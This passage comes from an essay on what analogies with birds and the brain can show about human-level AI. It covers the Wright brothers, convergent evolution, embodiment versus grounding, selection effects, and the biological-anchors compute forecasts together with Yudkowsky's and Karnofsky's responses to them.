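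The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each analogy is only as good as the particular fact that supports it. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon that had the shape and movement of mountain shadows on Earth, and concluded that the Moon has mountains. He also saw depressions that looked like seas, but the Moon has no seas. Both analogies compared the Moon with Earth. The first worked because anything that casts such a shadow, on the Moon or on Earth, has to stick up into the sunlight. The second failed because a depression can look like a sea without having any water in it.

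Norton also points out that people usually recognize a false analogy only after they have learned more about the target. In the eighteenth century, heat seemed to flow from hot things to cold ones much as a fluid spreads out, and scientists concluded that the total amount of heat never changes. The analogy was reasonable until James Joule and others showed that work turns into heat.

### Kokotajlo's argument

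People often take the differences between brains and artificial neural networks as a sign that advanced AI is a long way off. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Brains seem to learn by a different rule from the one engineers use. They also grow new neurons, and they contain supporting cells and chemical signals with no counterpart in these programs.

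The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that it is almost no sign at all.

1. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complex, efficient and hard for us to understand, even where a simple and wasteful design would serve human purposes.
2. So if a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for advanced AI, our brains would still look the way they do.
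3. So the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence that advanced AI is hard to build.

His argument is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might be worse than people at some things, but the argument applies equally well to human-level AI.

He gives several reasons for the first step. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and not fit through the birth canal, so evolution had to get more out of a small one. An animal can't spend ten times longer learning in childhood, because a predator would probably kill it first, so it is better off with some instincts from birth. Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it can produce clever refinements with little added difficulty. And animals that could learn anything but had no particular interest in reproducing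 would soon die out, so much of the brain's complexity may be there to give us the right motives rather than to make us clever.

We can put the third step in terms of probability. Let "hard" mean that no simple design is enough, and "easy" mean that one is. Then

odds of hard after seeing the brain = odds before × P(complex brain if hard) / P(complex brain if easy).

If Kokotajlo is right, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly change. Someone might instead think that evolution would have produced a simple brain half the time if a simple one were enough. The fraction is then 2, and even odds should become two to one that complexity is needed. That is some evidence, but far too little to justify the confidence with which people cite the brain's complexity.

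I think the argument succeeds, but it only removes a reason to think that AI is hard, without giving any reason to think that it is easy.

Kokotajlo also says that a better appeal to the brain would have to show that AI probably needs the feature in question, and that people won't work out how to supply it soon after they can make networks big enough and train them for long enough. He thinks a decent argument of this kind may exist for the brain's ability to learn from little data, though it had not convinced him. The first condition is a claim about what AI requires, and the fact that the brain has a feature is not enough to establish it.

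### The graph of engines

Kokotajlo also uses flight to suggest that size and training time may be to AI what engine power was to aeroplanes. He plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines by year, with a horizontal bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. The first aeroplane flew at about the time improving engines reached that bar, as he had guessed before he saw the data. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

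He explains that the data are rough. They leave out engines whose power or weight his assistant could not find, many of the steam engine weights include the whole locomotive, and the bar comes from one species of bird. He doubts that better data would change the results much.

People at the time partly agreed with him. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the Wright brothers, introduced the lecture published as Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). He recalled that engineers who studied flight had soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Fifteen years before the lecture, the lightest steam engine weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. The engine the Wrights flew with in 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower (179 pounds for 12 horsepower).

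But in the lecture itself Wright said that light enough engines already existed and that the unsolved problem was how to balance and steer. There was good evidence for this. In 1896 Samuel Langley's steam-driven model had flown about 3,000 feet with nobody on board. Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane* recounts that Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 on a powered machine and given up. Otto Lilienthal had died in a glider, which needs no engine. So a light engine was necessary but not sufficient for a machine like the Wrights'. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade also assumes that, without the Wrights, somebody else would soon have learned to control an aeroplane. That may well be true, since many people were trying, but we can't learn it from a graph of engines.

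His own example shows how easy it is to underrate control. He says that with engines a hundred times more powerful, very crude designs would fly, and he imagines a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and its weight hung low to keep it upright. He later admitted that hanging the weight low doesn't help. When the craft tips, the rotors' thrust tips with it, so nothing turns it upright again. More power would make many other parts of the problem easier, but this craft would still need a way to balance.

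The comparison with engines does well on Bartha's first test, because we know why power and weight matter to an aeroplane, which has to lift its own engine. It does less well on the second, which requires a reason to think that size and training time matter to intelligence in a similar way. Kokotajlo says in his appendix that he has not given one. The two cases may also differ in an important way, since flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like to see a study of other machines with a natural counterpart, which seems right to me.

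### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Someone who wants AI researchers to study the brain can cite the same history. In 1899 the Wright brothers read a book about birds. According to Orville's account, reprinted in the foreword to his *How We Made The First Flight*, they saw nothing in a bird's means of flight that people could not build on a larger scale.

The risky part of the analogy was "on a larger scale." As boys, the Wright brothers had owned a toy helicopter driven by rubber bands, and had built bigger and bigger copies of it. The bigger the copy, the worse it flew. They did not yet know that a machine twice as long needs eight times the power. The analogy failed even though the source and the target were the same toy in two sizes, because the boys had no reason to think the difference in size was important.

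They learned more from birds about balance. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of May 1900, Wright says that buzzards level themselves after a gust by twisting the tips of their wings in opposite directions. One tip then meets the air at a steeper angle and gets more lift than the other, so the bird rolls. He planned to use the same principle in his glider. Birds were not his only source. The Library of Congress' *The Dream of Flight* traces the idea of twisting the wings to a moment when he absent-mindedly twisted a box for a bicycle tube.

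Wright also saw how buzzards recover from gusts, but he did not copy their method. In *Observations on Soaring*, his diary for September 1900, he noted that when a gust tips a buzzard's nose up, the bird drops its wings well below its body, and the body's momentum swings the nose down again. The brothers' glider instead had a movable surface at the front to bring the nose down. The table below compares some features of birds with the aeroplane of 1903.

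| Birds | What it does for the bird | The 1903 aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Curved wings | Get lift from the moving air | Curved wings |
| Twisted wing tips | Roll the bird back to level | Wings that the pilot could twist |
| Wings dropped below the body | Bring the nose down after a gust | Movable surface in front |
| Flapping | Drives the bird forward | Two propellers |
| Feathers | Form a light surface that can change shape and regrow | Cloth on a wooden frame |

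So both uses of the history are right, since Kokotajlo can point to the flapping and the feathers, and his opponent to the curved wings and the twisting tips. Almost everything in the middle column carried over to the aeroplane, but only some of the first column did. Even twisting the wings proved unnecessary, because later aeroplanes have stiff wings with hinged flaps, which also give one side more lift than the other.

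The aeroplane also needed a movable upright rudder, which birds don't have. When the brothers twisted the wings in free flight, the side with the steeper angle sometimes sank, because it met more air resistance and slowed down. The rudder fixed this. Nobody could have learned from looking at a bird that this machine would need one.

### Telling the wings from the feathers

The middle column is easy to fill in now, but it was much harder in 1900, when experts' measurements of wind pressure on a flat plate differed by 50 percent. After two years the Wright brothers gave up on the published figures and made their own measurements. They tested nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. From these tests they learned how lift depends on shape and angle, which let them design wings, and then propellers, which they treated as wings moving in a spiral. One of their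 assistants had seen the same birds and the same glider, but he didn't know what holds a wing up. After watching the glider hang in the wind, he thought that all it needed to stay up for good was a coat of feathers to make it light.

With the brain, we are closer to the assistant's position. We can fill in the first column, but for many items nobody can say with confidence what they contribute to thinking, or whether something else could do the same job. Kokotajlo matches the items on his opponents' list with features of birds, pairing neurons that regrow with feathers that regrow, and the chemistry inside cells with the way air seeps between feathers. This is a fair way to show that a list of differences proves little. But it can't show that the chemistry is like the feathers rather than the curve of the wing, which is what the two sides disagree about.

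### What an analogy can support

An analogy can support a claim that something is possible. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so no law of nature forbids heavier-than-air flight. Arguments about AI use the brain in the same way, to support the claim that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. An analogy can also make an idea plausible enough to be worth testing, and Franklin claimed no more than that when he asked for an experiment. Finally, an analogy can suggest where to look. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards because they had solved the problem he was working on, and he got at least one good idea from them.

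An analogy rarely shows that something is necessary. In the nineteenth century, physicists knew that sound waves travel through air and water waves through water. They had good evidence that light is a wave too, so they concluded that it also needs a medium, which they called the ether. By the usual standards this was a strong analogy, with two sources and a causal connection in each. But the sources showed only how those waves travel, and light doesn't need a medium. Physicists dropped the ether after Einstein's theory of relativity.

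We need a general law, like the one behind the rocket equation, to get from how something works in one case to how it has to work in every case. For flight, the law is that anything denser than air that stays up by pushing air down has to give the air enough downward momentum each second to balance its own weight. Watching birds might help someone discover the law, but the evidence for it comes from mechanics. The nineteenth-century logician Stanley Jevons, whom Norton quotes, advised people to look for the general law behind an analogy rather than be satisfied with the analogy alone.

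Every intelligent creature we know of has a body. Concluding from this that human-level AI needs one is much like the physicists' reasoning about the ether. The observation is a good reason to give a machine a body and see whether it learns better, but not to call a body necessary.

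## What does the human brain show about what is needed?

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees has human-level intelligence, so people on all sides of the argument about AI appeal to it. Some think it shows that intelligence needs a body, while others think it shows that engineers will soon build human-level AI, since evolution produced the brain without understanding how intelligence works.

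### What one working example proves

An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing an example. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and does the full range of human cognitive work. If it does this by physical processes, as nearly all neuroscientists believe, then no law of nature prevents a physical system from having general intelligence. (Someone who thinks that the mind depends on an immaterial soul would reject the "if".)

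The brain also shows that certain resources are enough, but they include more than the organ itself. To become an adult who can do algebra, a newborn needs a body, many years of growth and learning, other people, and a language that earlier generations developed. Together with the brain, these are enough for an intelligence of the brain's design, but a machine of another design might need more of some things and less of others.

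The brain can also show that something is not required. Companies train language models on trillions of words, while a person hears perhaps a few hundred million by the age of twenty. So human-level intelligence does not require trillions of words, although a language model might need that many to reach it.

We can't prove from the human brain that any of its features is necessary for human-level intelligence. The brain has neurons, folds, a blood supply and two halves, and we can't tell just from the fact that it works which of these are necessary, like the carry lever of the brass adding machine, and which are incidental, like the bell.

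### The same job done by different parts

Philosophers call a mental state or process *multiply realisable* if physically different systems can have it. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in 1967 to attack the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. If pain were a particular physical state, every creature in pain would be in that state. But mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, and their brains are very different. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives memory as another example, since the hippocampus helps people remember and structures called mushroom bodies help bees remember.

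Jerry Fodor extended the argument to psychology as a whole in 1974. He argued that a psychological law might hold for many creatures whose brains don't belong to any one kind that physics recognizes. Fodor and Ned Block had compared mental states to mousetraps, which we define by what they do and can build in many ways.

If intelligence is like a mousetrap, which can be built in many ways, then a list of the brain's parts is not a list of requirements. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes several objections to this idea, and Lawrence Shapiro's bears most directly on AI. He argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two different ways of pulling a cork, because they share all the properties that do the pulling. Two devices that share few of those properties may both count as corkscrews, but then we can say hardly anything about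 corkscrews in general except that they remove corks.

This is awkward for a psychologist who wants general laws about very different minds, but either possibility would be useful to someone who wants to know what human-level AI requires. If all the systems that can do human cognitive work share certain properties that enable them to do it, those properties are good candidates for necessary conditions. If the systems share very little, human-level AI requires very little beyond the ability to do the work. Studying human brains alone can't show which is true, so researchers look for systems that differ from them.

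### Crows and octopuses

One way to find out which features of the human brain are needed for intelligence is to look at animals that evolved similar abilities separately (convergent evolution). Many neuroscientists believe that complex thought needs a large brain and an isocortex, the layered sheet that covers much of a mammal's brain. *Why Birds Are Smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) points out that crows and parrots have neither. Their brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, yet their cognitive abilities are comparable to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams.

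So thinking at a chimpanzee's level probably doesn't require an isocortex. However, *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* cautions that many of the skills reported in crows could be adaptations to particular tasks, such as hiding food, rather than signs of a general ability to solve new problems.

Güntürkün and his co-authors also draw a positive conclusion. They list four features that birds and mammals evolved separately and that complex thought may require:

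- many neurons in the parts of the pallium (the upper forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals) that combine information
- an area that does the work of the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information
- flexible patterns of activity that hold several things in working memory

They call these features "hard to replace". Ruhr University Bochum's *What Makes Birds So Smart* (2024) goes a little further and finds a "strong case" that these features are among the basic mechanisms behind cognition.

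The strength of that case depends on how separate the bird and mammal lineages are. Their last common ancestor was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), a series of studies published in *Science* that February provided the best evidence that birds and mammals developed their circuits for intelligence independently. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, geckos and mice and found that circuits that do the same job grow at different times and from different regions of the brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo likens these circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

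The evolution of wings is a good comparison, and it also suggests how we could go wrong in inferring what intelligence needs from what birds and mammals share. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both started with forelimbs that had bones. Someone who had studied only birds and bats might conclude that a wing needs bones, but a fly's wing has none. The common ancestor of birds and mammals already had neurons, dopamine and a pallium, so we would expect to find these in both lineages whether or not intelligence needs them.

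Octopuses are more distantly related to us. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) report in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have no pallium, but they remember, use tools and communicate by sight, so none of these abilities requires one. But they are not known to match chimpanzees in intelligence, so more complex thought may still require a pallium.

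A few lineages are also a small sample. Suppose 70 percent of the workable designs within evolution's reach have some feature. Two independent lineages would then both have it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), even though 30 percent of workable designs lack it. Ten lineages would all have it only about 3 percent of the time, so finding it in all ten would be much better evidence that it is needed. But all ten would be made of cells, and a feature that is hard to replace in an animal might be easy to replace on a chip.

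### Missing parts

A second method is to study people who lack part of the brain. In 2022 Greta Tuckute and colleagues at MIT described a woman who had grown up without a left temporal lobe, a region that most people rely on to understand language. Her language was normal. Brain scans showed that the right half of her brain was handling it, and that her left frontal lobe, though intact, had not developed its usual language areas.

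One such person is enough to show that human language doesn't require a left temporal lobe. Language may still require what the left temporal lobe normally does, since similar tissue on the other side of her brain had apparently taken over the job. We learn more from cases like hers about where a function can be located than about what mechanism it needs.

Experiments on ferrets have the same limitation. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. According to Polger, sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that the rewired hearing area had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a visual area. If so, the experiments might be evidence that vision in ferrets needs that anatomy, wherever in the brain it grows.

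The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually recover a lost ability only partially after brain damage. This is evidence that the human design depends on the damaged part.

### Models with a feature removed

Researchers can remove a feature from a computer model and keep everything else the same. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites models that learned about the physical world only by watching. Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind built one of them, described in 2022. It had no body, and they trained it on computer-generated videos of moving objects. They then showed it impossible events, such as one solid object passing through another. Its predictions were less accurate for these events than for possible ones, much as babies look longer at things that surprise them.

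The researchers also tested versions of the model that had to work without separate objects. These did much worse than the full model, which received each scene already divided into objects. So a system can learn some basic physics without a body, but this kind of system, with this amount of training, needed to represent objects. The second finding is about one design, while the first applies more widely because one counterexample is enough to show that such learning doesn't require a body. But the first finding covers only a few simple facts about objects, a small part of the full range of cognitive work.

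### The argument from evolution

Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both used the evolution of the human brain to argue that human-level AI can't be very hard to build. They reason that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom spell out the steps of this argument.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
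2. If so, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They point out that the third step depends on optimism about engineers, and that evolution doesn't support that optimism. Most of their paper is about the second step, which is less obvious than it sounds.

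Imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would look back and find that evolution had succeeded. If intelligence appeared on most planets with life, the inhabitants of each would find the same thing. It is like interviewing only lottery winners, who all bought a winning ticket, however poor the odds were. This is an observation selection effect: we could not have observed a failure, because nobody would have been there to observe it. In terms of probability,

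odds of easy after seeing our success = odds before × P(observers see success if easy) / P(observers see success if hard).

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay the same.

This calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that our existence is a reason to believe in a world with many observers. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so people who accept the self-indication assumption become almost certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that, even if all the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence is hard to evolve, such a person should still bet ten billion dollars to win a cent that it is easy. They acknowledge that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so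 little observation. This seems a good reason to see what can be said without the self-indication assumption.

Because of a selection effect, observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, however unlikely it was to evolve, but the effect doesn't guarantee that they will also find clever crows or octopuses. The existence of these animals suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to tool use and complex learning is not extraordinarily hard. But the worm from which both humans and octopuses descend may already have had a feature that was very unlikely to evolve, and there may be a very hard step between crow intelligence and human intelligence.

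The other evidence is timing. Suppose that intelligence depends on n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and it may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets like ours where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears as early as it did here is therefore about

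(4.5 / 5.6)^n.

For seven steps, this probability is about one in five, so our timing would not be surprising. For a hundred steps, it is less than one in a billion. Under this model, a long series of hard steps is therefore very unlikely, but a few are possible, and even one could be hard enough to make intelligence very rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps, and that people appeared when they did because Earth's surface became habitable for different kinds of life in stages.

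Shulman and Bostrom fairly conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution without destroying it. Even if the argument fully succeeded, it would only tell us how hard it is to find a design for intelligence, not what the design must contain. Whether or not it succeeds, the human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, even if such intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000.

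### Two arguments about bodies

Embodiment is a good test case, because two papers from January 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether general intelligence requires it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. Its argument has three premises.

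1. The only intelligent agents that everyone agrees on have bodies.
2. If intelligence means adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, many animals show embodied intelligence.
3. The complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with the more advanced behaviour of people.

All three premises could be true even if a body were unnecessary. The first has the same form as the argument that light needs a medium because other waves do. Every agreed example of intelligence also contains water, but nobody lists water as a requirement. The second premise nearly assumes the conclusion, since only something with a body could survive and reproduce as an organism does. The third shows only that human intelligence developed from the intelligence of animals with bodies. Calling the conclusion a hypothesis is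 therefore about right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, go further and call the integration of learning with real-world interaction "essential" for reaching AGI, but their survey of how such systems work doesn't establish that.

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs *grounding*, a consistent connection between symbols and the things outside them that they stand for. A person who knows no Chinese can't learn the language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. They need something to connect at least some of the words to the world.

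1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
2. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text from the statistics of text.
3. The other three abilities require grounding, because the agent needs something outside its symbols to tell it which results are good and what its actions cause.
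4. None of the three requires a body, because a digital environment with consistent rules can supply this feedback, as it does for programs that learn chess or Go by playing.
5. So intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, and the argument for each claim has a gap. To show that a body is unnecessary, they need a single agent that has all four abilities without a body. Their real examples each have only some of the abilities, and the agent that has all four is an imaginary language model that earns money on the Internet. To show that grounding is necessary, they would have to show that every intelligent agent needs at least one of the three grounded abilities. They argue that the four abilities together satisfy five published definitions of intelligence and that prediction alone satisfies none, but an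 agent might satisfy a definition in some way they haven't considered.

They are also arguing about intelligence in general, not human-level AI. They say an agent in a digital world can be intelligent without understanding physical objects. But the full range of human cognitive work includes tasks that need this understanding, such as planning how to get a sofa up a staircase. They concede that although physical intuition is possible in principle without a body, a body "may be the only tractable way" to get it. That would make embodiment a route-relative requirement for human-level AI, which is close to what an engineer at the workshop might want to know.

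The disagreement is also partly about what "embodied" means. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act in an environment, while Ma and Narayanan use the word only for things with a presence in the physical world.

| System | Embodied, for Fellous and colleagues? | Embodied, for Ma and Narayanan? | Grounded, for Ma and Narayanan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
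| Simulated animal in a simulated landscape | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program that works on the Internet and learns from the results | Unclear, since it acts but has no body shape | No | Yes |
| Program that only predicts text | No | No | Disputed |

A simulated animal with human-level intelligence would therefore be consistent with both papers. They really disagree about the program on the Internet.

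### Can animals settle it?

Every animal has had a body, and every animal that learned anything got feedback from the world through its body. We should expect this equally whether intelligence needs a body or only grounding, because natural selection works on organisms, and an organism without a body can't eat or reproduce. The evidence therefore can't favour either hypothesis. Studying more species, or a second planet where life evolved in the same way, would not change this.

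People with very limited movement come closer to separating the two. Unlike Stephen Hawking, children with spinal muscular atrophy have weak muscles from early in life, and many never walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease and found that their intelligence was in the normal range. So intelligence can develop normally with much less physical activity than most children get. But these children could still see, hear, touch and ask other people to do things, so they had both bodies and grounding.

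Only a system with grounding but no body could distinguish the hypothesis that human-level intelligence needs a body from the hypothesis that it needs only grounding. Evolution can't produce such a system, but engineers can. If a program that had only ever acted on the Internet could do the full range of human cognitive work, including reasoning about physical objects, it would refute the claim that human-level AI needs a physical body. If the program failed, the lack of a body would be one of many possible explanations.

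## Can the computing power required be estimated in advance?

Since the 1980s, people have been estimating how much computing power intelligence needs, though nobody has estimated how much of a body or how much grounding it needs. The estimates are usually in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The best-known ones are all based on the brain or its evolution.

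### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec got his estimate of 10 trillion (10^13) operations a second from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists knew more about what it computes than about any other part of the nervous system. It looks for edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 operations to do this at one point, so matching a retina takes

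10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 operations a second.

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but about 100,000 times the volume. Moravec settled on a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10^13.

This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. To predict human-level AI around 2010, he also had to assume that somebody would find the right program soon after computers were fast enough. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10^13 operations a second in 2002, but nobody had built human-level AI by 2010. That counts against the second assumption but not the first, because the Earth Simulator might have been able to run the right program if somebody had found it.

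In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough estimate for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His simplest method counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and on average a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and about once a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second to match the brain. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough given the right software, though he did not claim that anyone would find that software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

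### Cotra's six anchors

These figures are for running a mind, and producing one may take far more computation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), also written at Open Philanthropy, estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her estimate assumes the methods of 2020 and a few years of work on the design, so it is a route-relative requirement. She compares it with six quantities from biology, which she calls anchors.

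| Anchor | What it measures | Median estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples that last about half a minute | 10^31 |
| Genome | Training a system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, on examples that last years | 3 × 10^33 |
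| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples of about a year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | The computing done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems already learned from far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on more text than a person could read in 3,000 years. For the evolution anchor, she assumed an average population of 10^21 creatures with nervous systems like those of tiny worms, each doing 10^4 FLOP a second, over 10^16 seconds.

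The three neural-network anchors use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP the system performs for each second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and N is the number of examples. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains. Cotra set F at around 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. N grows with the size of the network. In one of her examples, a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. Her short-horizon median corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 examples, since 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 is roughly 10^31.

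If the horizon is nine hours instead of half a minute, training takes a thousand times as much computing power. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible. A program that answers customers' calls can get useful feedback within minutes. But she thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have produced that ability by selecting animals for how they fared over months or years. The horizon could be shorter if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, or if people reward good steps along the way.

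She also had some direct evidence against the lowest amounts. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019 and cost around $1 million. If that much computing power, or even a few hundred times as much, had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27, which moved the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28.

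The genome anchor faces a similar problem. If training needed only as many adjustable numbers as a mouse's genome has bytes, a system that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost a little over $2 million, but nobody had made one. Both arguments are evidence about the requirement itself, but only for methods people had already thought of.

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of about 65 percent, including 30 percent for the medium horizon. The other three anchors shared 25 percent, and the last 10 percent was for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. She then projected how much computing power people could afford. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

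### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that this kind of calculation can't work, however carefully someone does it. His objection to Moravec's date applies to Cotra's too, because the computing power required depends on how much people know about building minds. Let C(k) be the least computing power with which people who have knowledge k could build it, and let A(t) be the computing power available at time t. Human-level AI becomes possible when

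A(t) ≥ C(k(t)).

People can chart A, but not k or C. The brain, he says, provides one not very useful data point about how much computing power evolution needed using methods very unlike ours.

Yudkowsky compares computing power with energy. It would be absurd to predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers learned to supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We don't know how the first human-level AI will use computation, but he thinks that if we did, we would find comparing its computing power with the brain's just as useless.

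The comparison with energy is a little unfair. More computation has repeatedly improved AI systems, while a chip that wastes more electricity on each operation gives no better answers. But this doesn't show how much computation a given level of ability requires, and the anchors depend on that figure.

In 1988 a programmer typically wrote a chess program and ran it without an enormous training phase first, so Moravec had little reason to count the computation used in training. Cotra counted it because by 2020 training took up most of the computation for a new system. A new method might make some other quantity more important to estimate.

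Cotra's model does allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that this assumption would have given absurd results in the past. It implies that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. But they had no good way to use that much computing power. In 2007 the winning entry in a contest to predict film ratings for Netflix averaged 107 models, because making a single model bigger didn't help much. At that level of knowledge, C may have been astronomically large.

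Because knowledge mostly accumulates, Yudkowsky expects C to fall, and he expects the first human-level AI to use some cheaper method than the ones Cotra describes. An imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy asks whether her estimate is then at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes her method would work at all. He suspected that networks like GPT-3, scaled up with the same training techniques, would stop improving not far beyond it. (Later systems went much further, but developers also changed how they trained them, so his guess has not had a clean test.)

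The spokesman then objects that Yudkowsky can't claim both that the estimate is uninformative and that it is predictably too high. Yudkowsky partly concedes this and revises his view to two claims. The first is that the anchors provide very little information about when AI will arrive, and the second is that he has other grounds for expecting it sooner than Cotra does. These claims are consistent, but the second now needs its own evidence.

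### Karnofsky's reply

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the numbers. He agrees that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from the huge amount of trial and error that the anchors describe. He also agrees that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle, since somebody has to find the right data and a way for the system to practise the hardest tasks a vast number of times.

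He argues that the anchors can limit which forecasts are reasonable. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run that anyone has thought might be needed, and they would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He would therefore be mildly surprised if there were still no transformative AI by then. He put the chance of it at 10 percent or more by 2036, 50 percent by 2060, and two in three by 2100.

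This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If one method would work with a certain amount of computing power, the most efficient method needs no more than that. If someone later discovers a method that needs less, the upper bound is still correct, though loose. But this bound depends on at least one method working, and nobody has shown that any of the six would.

The evolution estimate comes closest to an upper bound, because evolution did produce human intelligence. But Cotra counted only the computation in animals' nervous systems, and a simulation would also have to compute their environment. The simulation might also fail, and because of the selection effect, we can't infer from our own existence how often evolution succeeds. So 10^41 FLOP is only a "soft" upper bound, which depends on several further assumptions.

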